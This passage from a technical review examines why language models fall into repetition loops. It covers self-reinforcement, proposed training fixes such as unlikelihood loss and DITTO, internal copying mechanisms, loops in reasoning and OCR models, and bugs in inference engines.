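For example, suppose that from the first copy to the second, the probability of "I" rises from 0.05 to 0.20, "love" from 0.10 to 0.60, and "oranges" from 0.02 to 0.70, while the full stop falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The average rises from 0.14 to 0.46. Three of the four tokens became more probable, so $\text{IP}_1$ is 75%. If some other word is more probable than "I" at the start of the second copy, only "love" and "oranges" are winners, and $\text{WR}_1$ is 50%.

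The experiment used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikitext-103 and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The effect doesn't depend on the sentence making sense, since random strings showed it too.

Real sentences started with higher probabilities than the random strings, and their probabilities rose faster with repetition, reaching a high level after a few copies. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it produces sentences to which the network already assigns high probability, and these gain the most from repetition. Sampling tends to produce less probable sentences, and a random draw can also break a loop that has started.

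The experiment changes only the number of copies, so it is good evidence that repetition itself raises a sentence's probability. The link with the starting probability is a correlation, because probable and improbable sentences also differ in other ways. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found the same rise in Pythia, a family of open models, during loops that the models generated themselves. Greedy decoding led to repetition for 82% of 16,000 ordinary sentence openings.

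A model can be correct to raise a sentence's probability each time it repeats. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a chant that repeats its sentence 90% of the time, while a sentence in any other document has a one in 10,000 chance of an immediate repeat. A reader who knows this should give the first repeat a probability of 0.02%, the same as the rate in Wikitext-103. After seeing one repeat, the reader should give another a probability of 43%, and after two, 90%. Even a perfect model would therefore show self-reinforcement. This doesn't explain why real models start repeating so easily in text that isn't a chant.

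### A theory that looks one word back

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They simplify the generator to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$, $n$ the size of the vocabulary, and $\zeta$ the share of word pairs with a probability above zero, so that an average word has $\zeta n$ possible successors. They define the average repetition probability as

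$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{\zeta^k n^k}\right).$$

The diagonal of $B^{k}$ holds each word's probability of returning to itself after $k$ steps, and $2k$ steps allow two rounds of the same loop. The trace sums the diagonal, and the denominator adjusts for the number of possible paths.

In the extreme case, greedy decoding, each word has one fixed successor, so the text must either end or return to an earlier word and repeat forever from there.

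Fu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on $R$ that grows when some word has a high inflow, which is the sum of the probabilities of reaching it from all other words. They infer that such words cause repetition, although a higher upper bound doesn't prove that $R$ itself is higher. Their remedy, rebalanced encoding, merges pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. In a language model, it cut the share of repeated word sequences to 15.6%, compared with 19.5% for nucleus sampling. People who rated 120 texts per method for repetition gave the two methods nearly equal average scores, 3.40 and 3.38.

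Xu and colleagues object that language models use much more context than the previous word. In a Markov chain, the probability of "oranges" after "love" is the same no matter how often the sentence has already occurred. If each word in the loop "but I like it" has a probability of 0.5, another round always has a probability of $0.5^4$, or about 6%, and ten more rounds about one in a trillion. If self-reinforcement in a language model has raised each word's probability to 0.99, another round has a probability of about 96%.

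Fu and colleagues extended their result to models that use more context, but the extension holds only if the extra context shifts the word probabilities by small random amounts that average to zero. Self-reinforcement is a large shift in one direction, so the extension doesn't cover it.

The inflow claim also does poorly when tested on actual models. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens. In 12 of 13 models, the token where most runs ended was in the top tenth for inflow. But common tokens have a high inflow because they are common. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the typical endpoint ranked at only the 32nd percentile for inflow.

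### The training objective and the unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective for repetition. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the next word of a human text. It doesn't specifically reward ranking that word first, which is what matters for greedy decoding, and it never trains the network on its own output. Their network's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so 49% of the time. In the network's greedy continuations, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

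The first comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. When many rare words could come next, the best single guess is often a common word such as "the", which is probably in the last 128 words. Even a perfect model's top predictions could therefore repeat recent words more often than people do.

Welleck and colleagues also changed the objective, which is a stronger test. Their unlikelihood loss penalises a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens at each step $t$:

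$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the token-level version, $C_t$ contains every earlier token except the correct next one. If the training text is "I love oranges. I love apples", then "oranges" is in $C_t$ when the model predicts "apples". With $\alpha = 1$, "oranges" adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

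The sequence-level version has the network generate a continuation, then penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. This trains the network on its own mistakes, but generating text during training is slow. Fewer than 1,500 updates were enough to reduce repetition substantially.

Changing the objective reduced repetition, but this doesn't show that the ordinary objective originally caused it. A penalty on repeated words should reduce repetition whatever its cause.

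### DITTO and the repetition a text needs

Xu and colleagues aimed their own method, DITTO, directly at self-reinforcement. They took sentences from the training corpus, repeated each until it filled the model's input, and fine-tuned the network on these artificial texts and ordinary ones in equal parts. For token $l$ in copy $n$, the loss on the artificial texts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\Big(1 - \big|\,p_{n,l} - \lambda \, p^{*}_{n-1,l}\big|\Big).$$

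The star means training treats the previous copy's probability as a fixed number. The loss is zero when the new probability is exactly $\lambda$ times the previous one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, if "oranges" had a probability of 0.6 in the last copy, the target is 0.3, and a new probability of 0.8 would give a loss of 0.69. Each further copy halves the target again.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods using greedy decoding on Wikitext-103. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

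| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

DITTO left far more repetition than the combined unlikelihood loss, but its texts resembled human writing more and its predictions of human text improved. Xu and colleagues found that texts from the combined loss were usually unrelated to the opening.

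They then repeated the 100-copy experiment on the retrained networks. Probabilities still rose with each copy after unlikelihood training, but fell quickly after DITTO. The comparison is biased towards DITTO, because its training texts were repeated sentences like those in the test.

Any such penalty can also suppress repetition that a text needs. A biography must repeat its subject's name, and a contract must use the same term for the same thing throughout. The token-level loss penalises a repeated word except where it is the correct next word. The sequence-level loss penalises a repeated name in the same way as a loop. After training with both losses, 0.08% of four-word sequences were repeats under nucleus sampling, far below the 1.1% in human text. DITTO came close to the human rate, at 0.98%. It is designed to penalise only repeats of whole sentences, though that could still be wrong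 for a song with a chorus.

### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace repetition in generated text to repetition in the training text. Their main measure is the share of two-word sequences that are repeats. "The cat and the cat" contains four such sequences, one of which is a repeat, so it scores 25%. They sorted each of five datasets by this score, cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

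Li and colleagues chose each network's training data, but sorting by repetition probably also sorts by topic and style, so the result is closer to a correlation than to a clean experiment. In their second study, they trained on complete datasets and hid each repeated sequence from the network's attention with a probability of 0.6 during training. As a control, they hid the same number of random words. The table gives the share of repeated two-word sequences under greedy decoding.

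| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| FreeLaw | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebText2 | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

All the networks in this table used the ordinary training objective, so that objective doesn't produce severe repetition by itself. The network also has to learn from repeated words that are visible to it. But the intervention left the repeated words in the training texts and only made them harder to copy, so the result supports an explanation based on learned copying as much as one based on the data.

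Hiding the words also made the network worse at predicting human text. On Wikitext-103, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, while hiding random words raised it only to 23.50. This may be partly because copying helps prediction. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier uses of words tied to a text's subject, an ordinary GPT-2 gave the next use a noticeably lower probability. Hiding earlier uses of grammatical words such as "the" made little difference.

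Li and colleagues argue that the other remedies work because they also penalise repetition in the data. The evidence for this is good in the case of rebalanced encoding. Merging all the high-inflow pairs lowered repetition from 47.1% to 41.9%, and merging only those that were repeats achieved most of that reduction (43.6%). Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs raised repetition to 52.4%.

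The evidence is weaker for ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words not yet in the text. Applying it to every earlier word lowered repetition to 12.5%, and applying it only to repeated words lowered it to 17.5%. But applying it to an equal number of randomly chosen earlier words lowered repetition to 23.0%, about 70% of the reduction from applying it to every earlier word, so penalising actual repeats can't be the only reason ScaleGrad works.

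The data explanation may also help account for why chatbots loop less than GPT-2 did. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored 47.8% for repetition before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15.1%, while fine-tuning on instruction data made from Wikitext-103 raised it to 54.1%. The two sets differ in much more than repetition, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

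Vera Zúñiga compared models trained on the same data, the Pile, a large public collection of texts. When shown only the last two tokens, Pythia-160m ended up repeating one token forever in 43% of runs, compared with 5% for the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125m. The study is observational, and the two models also differ in details such as their training schedules. The two-token window is also a severe restriction. When it grew to 16 tokens, four of the six models had no runs that ended on a repeating token. The result suggests that training data alone doesn't determine how a network handles very short contexts.

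### Copying inside the network

Some attention heads specialise in copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier. If A was followed by B, these heads make B more probable after the next A. In "I love oranges. I love", an induction head would find the earlier "love" and make "oranges" more probable. The rule works for any A and B, which fits Xu and colleagues' result for random words.

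*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* shows that a network's ability to continue a repetition depends on what training rewards. Masking tokens that the network could have copied from the context lowered its accuracy at continuing a repeated string of random tokens by 66%, and a stricter version lowered it by 89%. The experiment is an intervention, but it measures how well a network continues a repetition it is given, not how often it starts one.

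In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for repetition in trained models. They recorded the activity of individual neurons in 1,000 looping texts per model, for the 30 tokens before a loop began and the 30 after. They call the neurons whose activity rose most "repetition neurons". Because the rise is only a correlation, they tested for a causal effect by switching these neurons off at the point where a loop began. This prevented up to 25% of loops, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons prevented.

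Adding activity to the same neurons while the model wrote ordinary text caused loops. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then copied what it had written before the change, so the neurons seem to promote copying in general rather than particular words. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, which suggests that disturbing a network in almost any way can make it repeat itself. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the problem to repetition neurons, but this figure is hard to interpret as a share of the cause because other parts of the network may take over when these neurons are off.

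Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, intervened on features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal vectors, found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder, that often corresponds to a recognisable idea. They strengthened one feature at a time and called it a repetition feature if the output became repetitive enough. Strengthening these features in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62 on questions that ask for lists, while strengthening ordinary features barely changed it. Some of that contrast is expected, because they had chosen the features for having this effect.

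Weakening the features, a more independent test, lowered the repetition score from 0.28 to 0.19. On ordinary questions, which had less repetition to remove, the score fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The score counts repeated single words, so it doesn't show how many of the prevented repeats were loops.

It is less clear how repetition neurons and induction heads work together. Hiraoka and Inui found that the two peaked in some of the same layers of Gemma-2B, but not consistently in Pythia or Llama. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a causal analysis by Doan and colleagues found that repetition neurons often amplify copying signals from induction heads. The survey also relies on the theory that loops occur when induction heads outweigh the other heads, but the paper that proposed it, *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition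 Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025), has been withdrawn.

Mahaut and Franzon's comparison suggests that copying may continue a loop that it did not start. They had Pythia produce the same looping text from either an ordinary opening or two copies of the looping passage. The model was confident from the first round after the ordinary opening, but after the two copies it became confident only later. Two attention heads supported the loop in both cases, though after the ordinary opening they reached full strength only once the passage had occurred twice. Another head supported the loop only after the ordinary opening.

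These measurements are correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon recorded what each head promoted without switching any heads off. They also chose the ordinary openings because greedy decoding looped on them, and this selection may explain some of the early confidence.

*On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation* (Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-2's attention to a story's opening changed much less between two identical sentences than between two different ones. Repetition itself can cause this similarity, because identical sentences should produce similar attention whatever started the loop. Dong and colleagues then shifted attention towards neglected earlier sentences as the model wrote, and the share of repeated sentences fell from 35.4% to 17.5%. Attention therefore affects repetition, although this doesn't establish that poor attention started the loops.

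### Loops in text recognition models

Loops are still a practical problem in 2026, particularly for small models that produce long outputs. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 496 documents in Brazilian Portuguese to test models that transcribe scanned pages. They counted an output as a loop if it reached the length limit and contained repeated text. One loop can nearly double the computing time and cost of answering a group of requests, because the model keeps writing until it reaches the limit.

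Cardoso and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on correct transcriptions. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable and the worse one less so. Wherever possible, they used outputs that looped as the worse examples. The table shows the share of pages that caused a loop.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
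|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO reduced loops in all five models, but most of the counts are small. For Nanonets, the fall from 1.61% to 0.20% is a drop from eight looping pages to one. The training pairs also rewarded accuracy and correct formatting, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the looping examples and how much from better transcription in general.

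Fine-tuning on correct transcriptions made Qwen2.5-VL-3B loop more often. Even after DPO, it looped on seven pages, compared with three before any training. Its transcription score rose from 0.549 to 0.793 out of 1 over the same training, so the untrained model had the fewest loops but also the least accurate transcriptions.

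## Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as developers fine-tuned models on instructions and answers, then returned with reasoning models. One reason is that reasoning models write more. If a model has a 1% chance of starting a loop in every 1,000 tokens, a 300-token answer will loop about 0.3% of the time, but 30,000 tokens of reasoning will loop 26% of the time. Reasoning models also learn from examples that restate the problem, recheck earlier steps and start again after a mistake, so going back over earlier material is a normal way for them to continue.

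Developers often try to prevent looping by adjusting the temperature. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition, and that the Qwen team advises against greedy decoding for Qwen3. In a small test in that paper, Qwen3-0.6B looped on grade-school mathematics at low temperatures when it wrote out its thinking, but did not loop on any of 20 problems when it answered directly.

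### Looping on competition mathematics

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

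The criterion is deliberately strict. Counting any ten-token string that appears ten times would raise OpenThinker3-1.5B's loop rate under greedy decoding from 30% to 84%. But nearly all the extra responses that the researchers read were false positives, in which the model had only reused a formula.

Every model looped at low temperatures, and less often as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and OpenThinker3-7B in 10%. Both are distilled models, which learn from text that a larger "teacher" model has written. Their teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A distilled model that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in what the distilled models learned. This explanation is sound but very general, since any difference between a distilled model and its teacher would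 count as such an error. Greedy responses to the same problem are often identical, so the 1,200 responses per model give little more information than 60 independent ones would, but the difference between 30% and 4% is still too large to be chance.

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. Hard problems may cause loops because the model can't find the next step, or because they take more working. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end, and they solved more of the easy problems.

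One AIME problem pairs twelve letters to make six two-letter words and requires the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the pairings correctly, then endlessly repeated that each word's two letters are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off where the final loop began and had the student and its teacher continue it with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's. On a second problem, the teacher also looped when it had to continue a text in which the student had already looped. Evidently, a confused context can cause a model to loop when it would otherwise have made progress.

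### A graph with one hard choice

Real reasoning has too many possible steps to measure the probability of each, so Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task. A start point leads to a hub, and five separate paths lead from the hub to different end points, one of which is the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections and must write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

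Jumping back is easy to learn, as is following a path without branches. The hard step is at the hub, where the model has to work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Proposition 3.1 describes what happens if it can't. Suppose that $n$ different steps are each correct equally often, in situations the model can't tell apart. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the training walk jumps back, $q_0$ the probability that the model gives to jumping back, and $q_i$ the probability that it gives to step $i$. The average training loss is

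$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i.$$

This is lowest when each probability equals the frequency of that step in the training data, so

$$q_0 = p \quad \text{and} \quad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and five indistinguishable steps, each step has probability 0.7/5, or 0.14, while jumping back has probability 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back, returns to the hub and makes the same choice again. With two indistinguishable steps, each has probability 0.35, so the model advances, although it takes the right path only half the time. A model that could distinguish the right step would give it probability 0.70.

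The proposition covers a single decision, but a Transformer, the type of network behind these models, can also see how often it has already jumped back. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained one with 85 million parameters. Under greedy decoding it often bounced between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, well below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths it learned the right choice and didn't loop. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the artificial models after fixing a software fault.)

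Loops also occurred without a hard step. In a second set of training walks, the walker picked a path at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it was wrong. The ideal model gives each path a probability of 0.20. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off and tended to favour the same paths on each visit to the hub, so greedy decoding kept retrying them. The model visited its favourite path an average of 12 times and reached the goal 44% of the time. Its second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same between 60% of consecutive visits, so the preference was not just a reaction to the path it had taken before.

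Pipis and colleagues call this a bias towards errors that persist over time. But greedy decoding could loop even if all five probabilities were equal, as long as it always broke ties the same way. The underlying problem is that the training walks were no less likely to take a path again after trying it. When the researchers lowered the probability of each such path by 0.1 in the training walks, the model never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

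Pipis and colleagues also reproduced the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues had measured with repeated sentences. They returned to the first task and made 0.1% of the training walks bounce between the start and the hub throughout. The model's probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, which it didn't do without those walks. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34. This supports the idea that a few repetitive documents, such as chants, are enough to make a loop hard to leave.

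### What a higher temperature hides

In the example with five indistinguishable steps, the model jumps back 30% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, so the probability of ten returns in a row is about six in a million. At a temperature of 0.2, it jumps back 90% of the time, and the probability of ten in a row is 35%. Raising the temperature to 1 breaks the loop, but the model still takes the right step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% for a perfect learner. If every wrong turn led back to the hub, the model would need an average of seven visits to choose correctly, while a perfect learner would need 1.4.

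The trained Transformer wasted steps in this way. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, its walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal 72% of the time. In the task with equally good paths, where its errors were small, its walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 steps against 29.9). The OpenThinker3 students also still wrote more than their teacher at high temperatures, though small models may need to write out more steps for other reasons.

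Training a model not to loop shows how much of the benefit of a high temperature comes from avoiding loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that collects looping outputs and finds the first token of the first repeat in each. The model is then trained to prefer other tokens that it already ranked as plausible at that point, while its other scores stay almost unchanged. This cut Qwen3.5-4B's loop rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%. For one of Liquid AI's own models, with 2.6 billion parameters, the loop rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%.

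After this training, both models scored best near greedy decoding and worse as the temperature approached 1. Before the training, the 2.6-billion-parameter model had scored better as the temperature rose and its loops became rarer. The training taught the models no new mathematics, so they could evidently already solve many of the problems they had looped on.

### Problems designed to cause loops

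*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to cause loops, 100 in each of seven types. Three types require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The others are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, shortest paths through a grid, and logic problems about what each person knows. The prompts include an instruction to show every step.

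The benchmark separates numerical loops, in which a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The total loop rate ranged from 62.00% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 4.71% for Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking switched on. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the closed ones at their default settings, so the two ends of the range aren't strictly comparable. These rates also don't describe ordinary use. The same 7B model looped on only two of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 (6.67%).

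The numerical count may also include correct answers. One published item asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. That number is 9,999 squared, so the correct answer is 9,999 followed by a decimal point and 700 zeros. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, this answer meets the definition of a loop. It isn't clear how many other items have this problem, but statement loops are the safer measure because of it. Statement loops also distinguish reasoning models from other models. The rates were 4.29% to 44.86% for the open reasoning models and at most 2.86% for base and instruction-tuned models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rate of 0.29%, or about two problems in 700.

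Raising the temperature mainly reduced statement loops. For the distilled 7B model, the rate of statement loops was 61.43% at a temperature of 0.1, 44.86% at 0.6 and 3.86% at 1.0. The rate of numerical loops fell less, from 30.64% to 17.14% and then 14.86% at the same temperatures.

### Ideas that repeat before the words do

Duan and colleagues found that a model often starts cycling through similar sentences before it repeats any text. They took responses that ended in statement loops, represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' last-layer vectors, and sorted the sentences into 200 groups. The model was cycling through the same few groups some time before the wording began to repeat. One group contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". OpenThinker3-1.5B did much the same on the letters problem, explaining alphabetical order in several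 ways before it settled on repeating one sentence.

The evidence from grouping sentences comes from a few individual cases in two models. Two sentences may share a group because both begin with "Wait" rather than because they express the same idea. A model that goes on to solve the problem may also revisit the same groups for a while.

Prediction is a stricter test. If the network's internal state changes before the text repeats, a program should be able to use that state to give a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell looping from normal sentences by their vectors. It gives sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is high if the vector resembles those found in loops. A method called cumulative sum then adds up the scores:

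$$S_i = \max(0, \; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

Here $r$ is the average score in responses that don't loop. The effect of an isolated high score on $S_i$ soon fades, but a series of high scores adds up. The alarm goes off when $S_i$ stays above a threshold $h$ for several sentences in a row. For example, if $r$ is 0.2, $h$ is 1.5 and the alarm requires three sentences in a row, scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 give sums of 0, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.5, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence.

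Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Removing the requirement for several sentences in a row increased the share of loops caught to 72% to 86%, but increased false alarms to 40% to 62%.

The method's false-alarm rate is too high for most uses, although Duan and colleagues describe it as low. For the distilled 7B model, the method caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal responses. If 5% of responses looped, only about one alarm in seven would be correct. Duan and colleagues set the threshold above the highest sum in a sample of 50 normal responses. A new response of the same kind should exceed that maximum only about 2% of the time, so the test responses probably differed from the sample.

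The method still does better than chance, which supports the claim that something changes before the words repeat. Stepping in early is also useful. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. The distilled 7B model finished its thinking in 80% of cases when they inserted the instruction after a loop had started, and in 88% when they inserted it at the early warning. They measured only whether the model finished, not whether its answer was correct.

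### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation, and conclude that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of this disagreement. The table shows results from AIME with greedy decoding and from LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6.

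| Model | AIME | LoopBench, statement | LoopBench, numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Within both families, larger models have fewer statement loops, though most of the drop comes before 14B. Numerical loops show no such pattern, and in Qwen3 they become more common as size increases. Counting both types of loop together hides the decline in statement loops. Pooling the families also hides it, because Qwen3-8B has fewer statement loops than the much larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

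Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty when decoding from all the open models, which may have shrunk some of the differences, while Pipis and colleagues used none. LoopBench also starts at 7B parameters, so it leaves out the smallest models, which loop most.

The two papers make different comparisons about distillation. Duan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, produces fewer loops of both kinds than Qwen3-8B. This shows that distilled models don't always loop more than others of their size. Pipis and colleagues claim that a student can loop more than its own teacher, and the OpenThinker3 students they used to show this aren't in LoopBench.

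The best evidence that model size affects looping comes from training models that differ in little else. On a version of the graph task, Pipis and colleagues' 12-layer Transformer never looped under greedy decoding, while a two-layer one returned to the start about 10 times per walk and a one-layer one about 53 times. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, makes a similar comparison at a realistic scale. The developers fine-tuned six models on nearly the same data, applied Liquid AI's loop training, and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. They tested the models after each stage on 3,061 prompts at three fairly low temperatures, counting any passage that repeated at least four times in a row as a loop.

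| Parameters | After fine-tuning | After loop training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B (4B active) | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B (23B active) | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model looped almost six times as often as the largest. The 36B model, which uses only 4B of its parameters for each token, looped more than the ordinary 32B one. The loop training removed the larger models' advantage, and the smallest model then looped least. Size therefore affects how often a model loops without such training, but suitable training can matter more. The test somewhat favours this training, because both drew prompts from the same collections and used the same loop detector.

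Other small models show similar gains. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives a loop rate of 14.98% after fine-tuning and 0.36% after preference training and reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping. On AIME, the Phi-4 model trained with a small amount of it looped about as often as the one trained without it (45% versus 43%).

### Long lists and loops in new words

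Larger models can still loop on ordinary requests. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long lists of facts at a temperature of 0.7. The 31B model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking on, and in none with thinking off. The smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations with thinking off. In one of these attempts, it got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" for all the others.

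When Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong repetition penalty on the E4B model, it began inventing commands in computer code instead of reusing correct ones that had already appeared. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that the internal features active during endless repetition are also active during normal repetition, so training a model to suppress them could impair normal repetition as well.

Lazaridis and colleagues instead edited a small number of components in each model, in one case a single neuron. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts. When they allowed longer outputs, the failures that remained in the 26B and 31B models were of a different kind, in which the model reworded the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens without settling it. Detectors that count repeated strings, including those behind the AIME and Jais 3 figures, can miss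 this kind of loop.

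## Incident reports from deployed chatbots

A chatbot can produce nonsense because of a fault in the software that runs the model, even if the model was trained well and the user's request is ordinary. Researchers seldom see such faults in laboratory studies because they usually run a model on one kind of machine for a short time. Most of the public evidence comes from bug reports and companies' own accounts of their failures.

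### Where the serving software can fail

An inference engine is the program that runs a language model. It splits the request into tokens, does the network's arithmetic, selects each next token and turns the tokens back into text. To save time, it processes many users' requests in a batch. An error at any of these steps can ruin the output.

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "a" a probability of 0.02. If the engine loses "Paris" and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, "a" rises to 0.40, and the remaining tokens rise from a combined 0.03 to 0.60. The network then has to continue from whichever token the engine picks.

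*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 929 bugs from five open-source engines. Of the 664 that occurred while an engine was loading a model or answering requests, 102 produced wrong tokens. The output was garbled characters in 37 cases, meaningless text in 20 and excessive repetition in 13. In the other 32, the output had an abnormal length or varied between machines or settings even with randomness switched off. One bug made the engine repeat the letter "e", which shows that repetitive output can come from the engine rather than the model.

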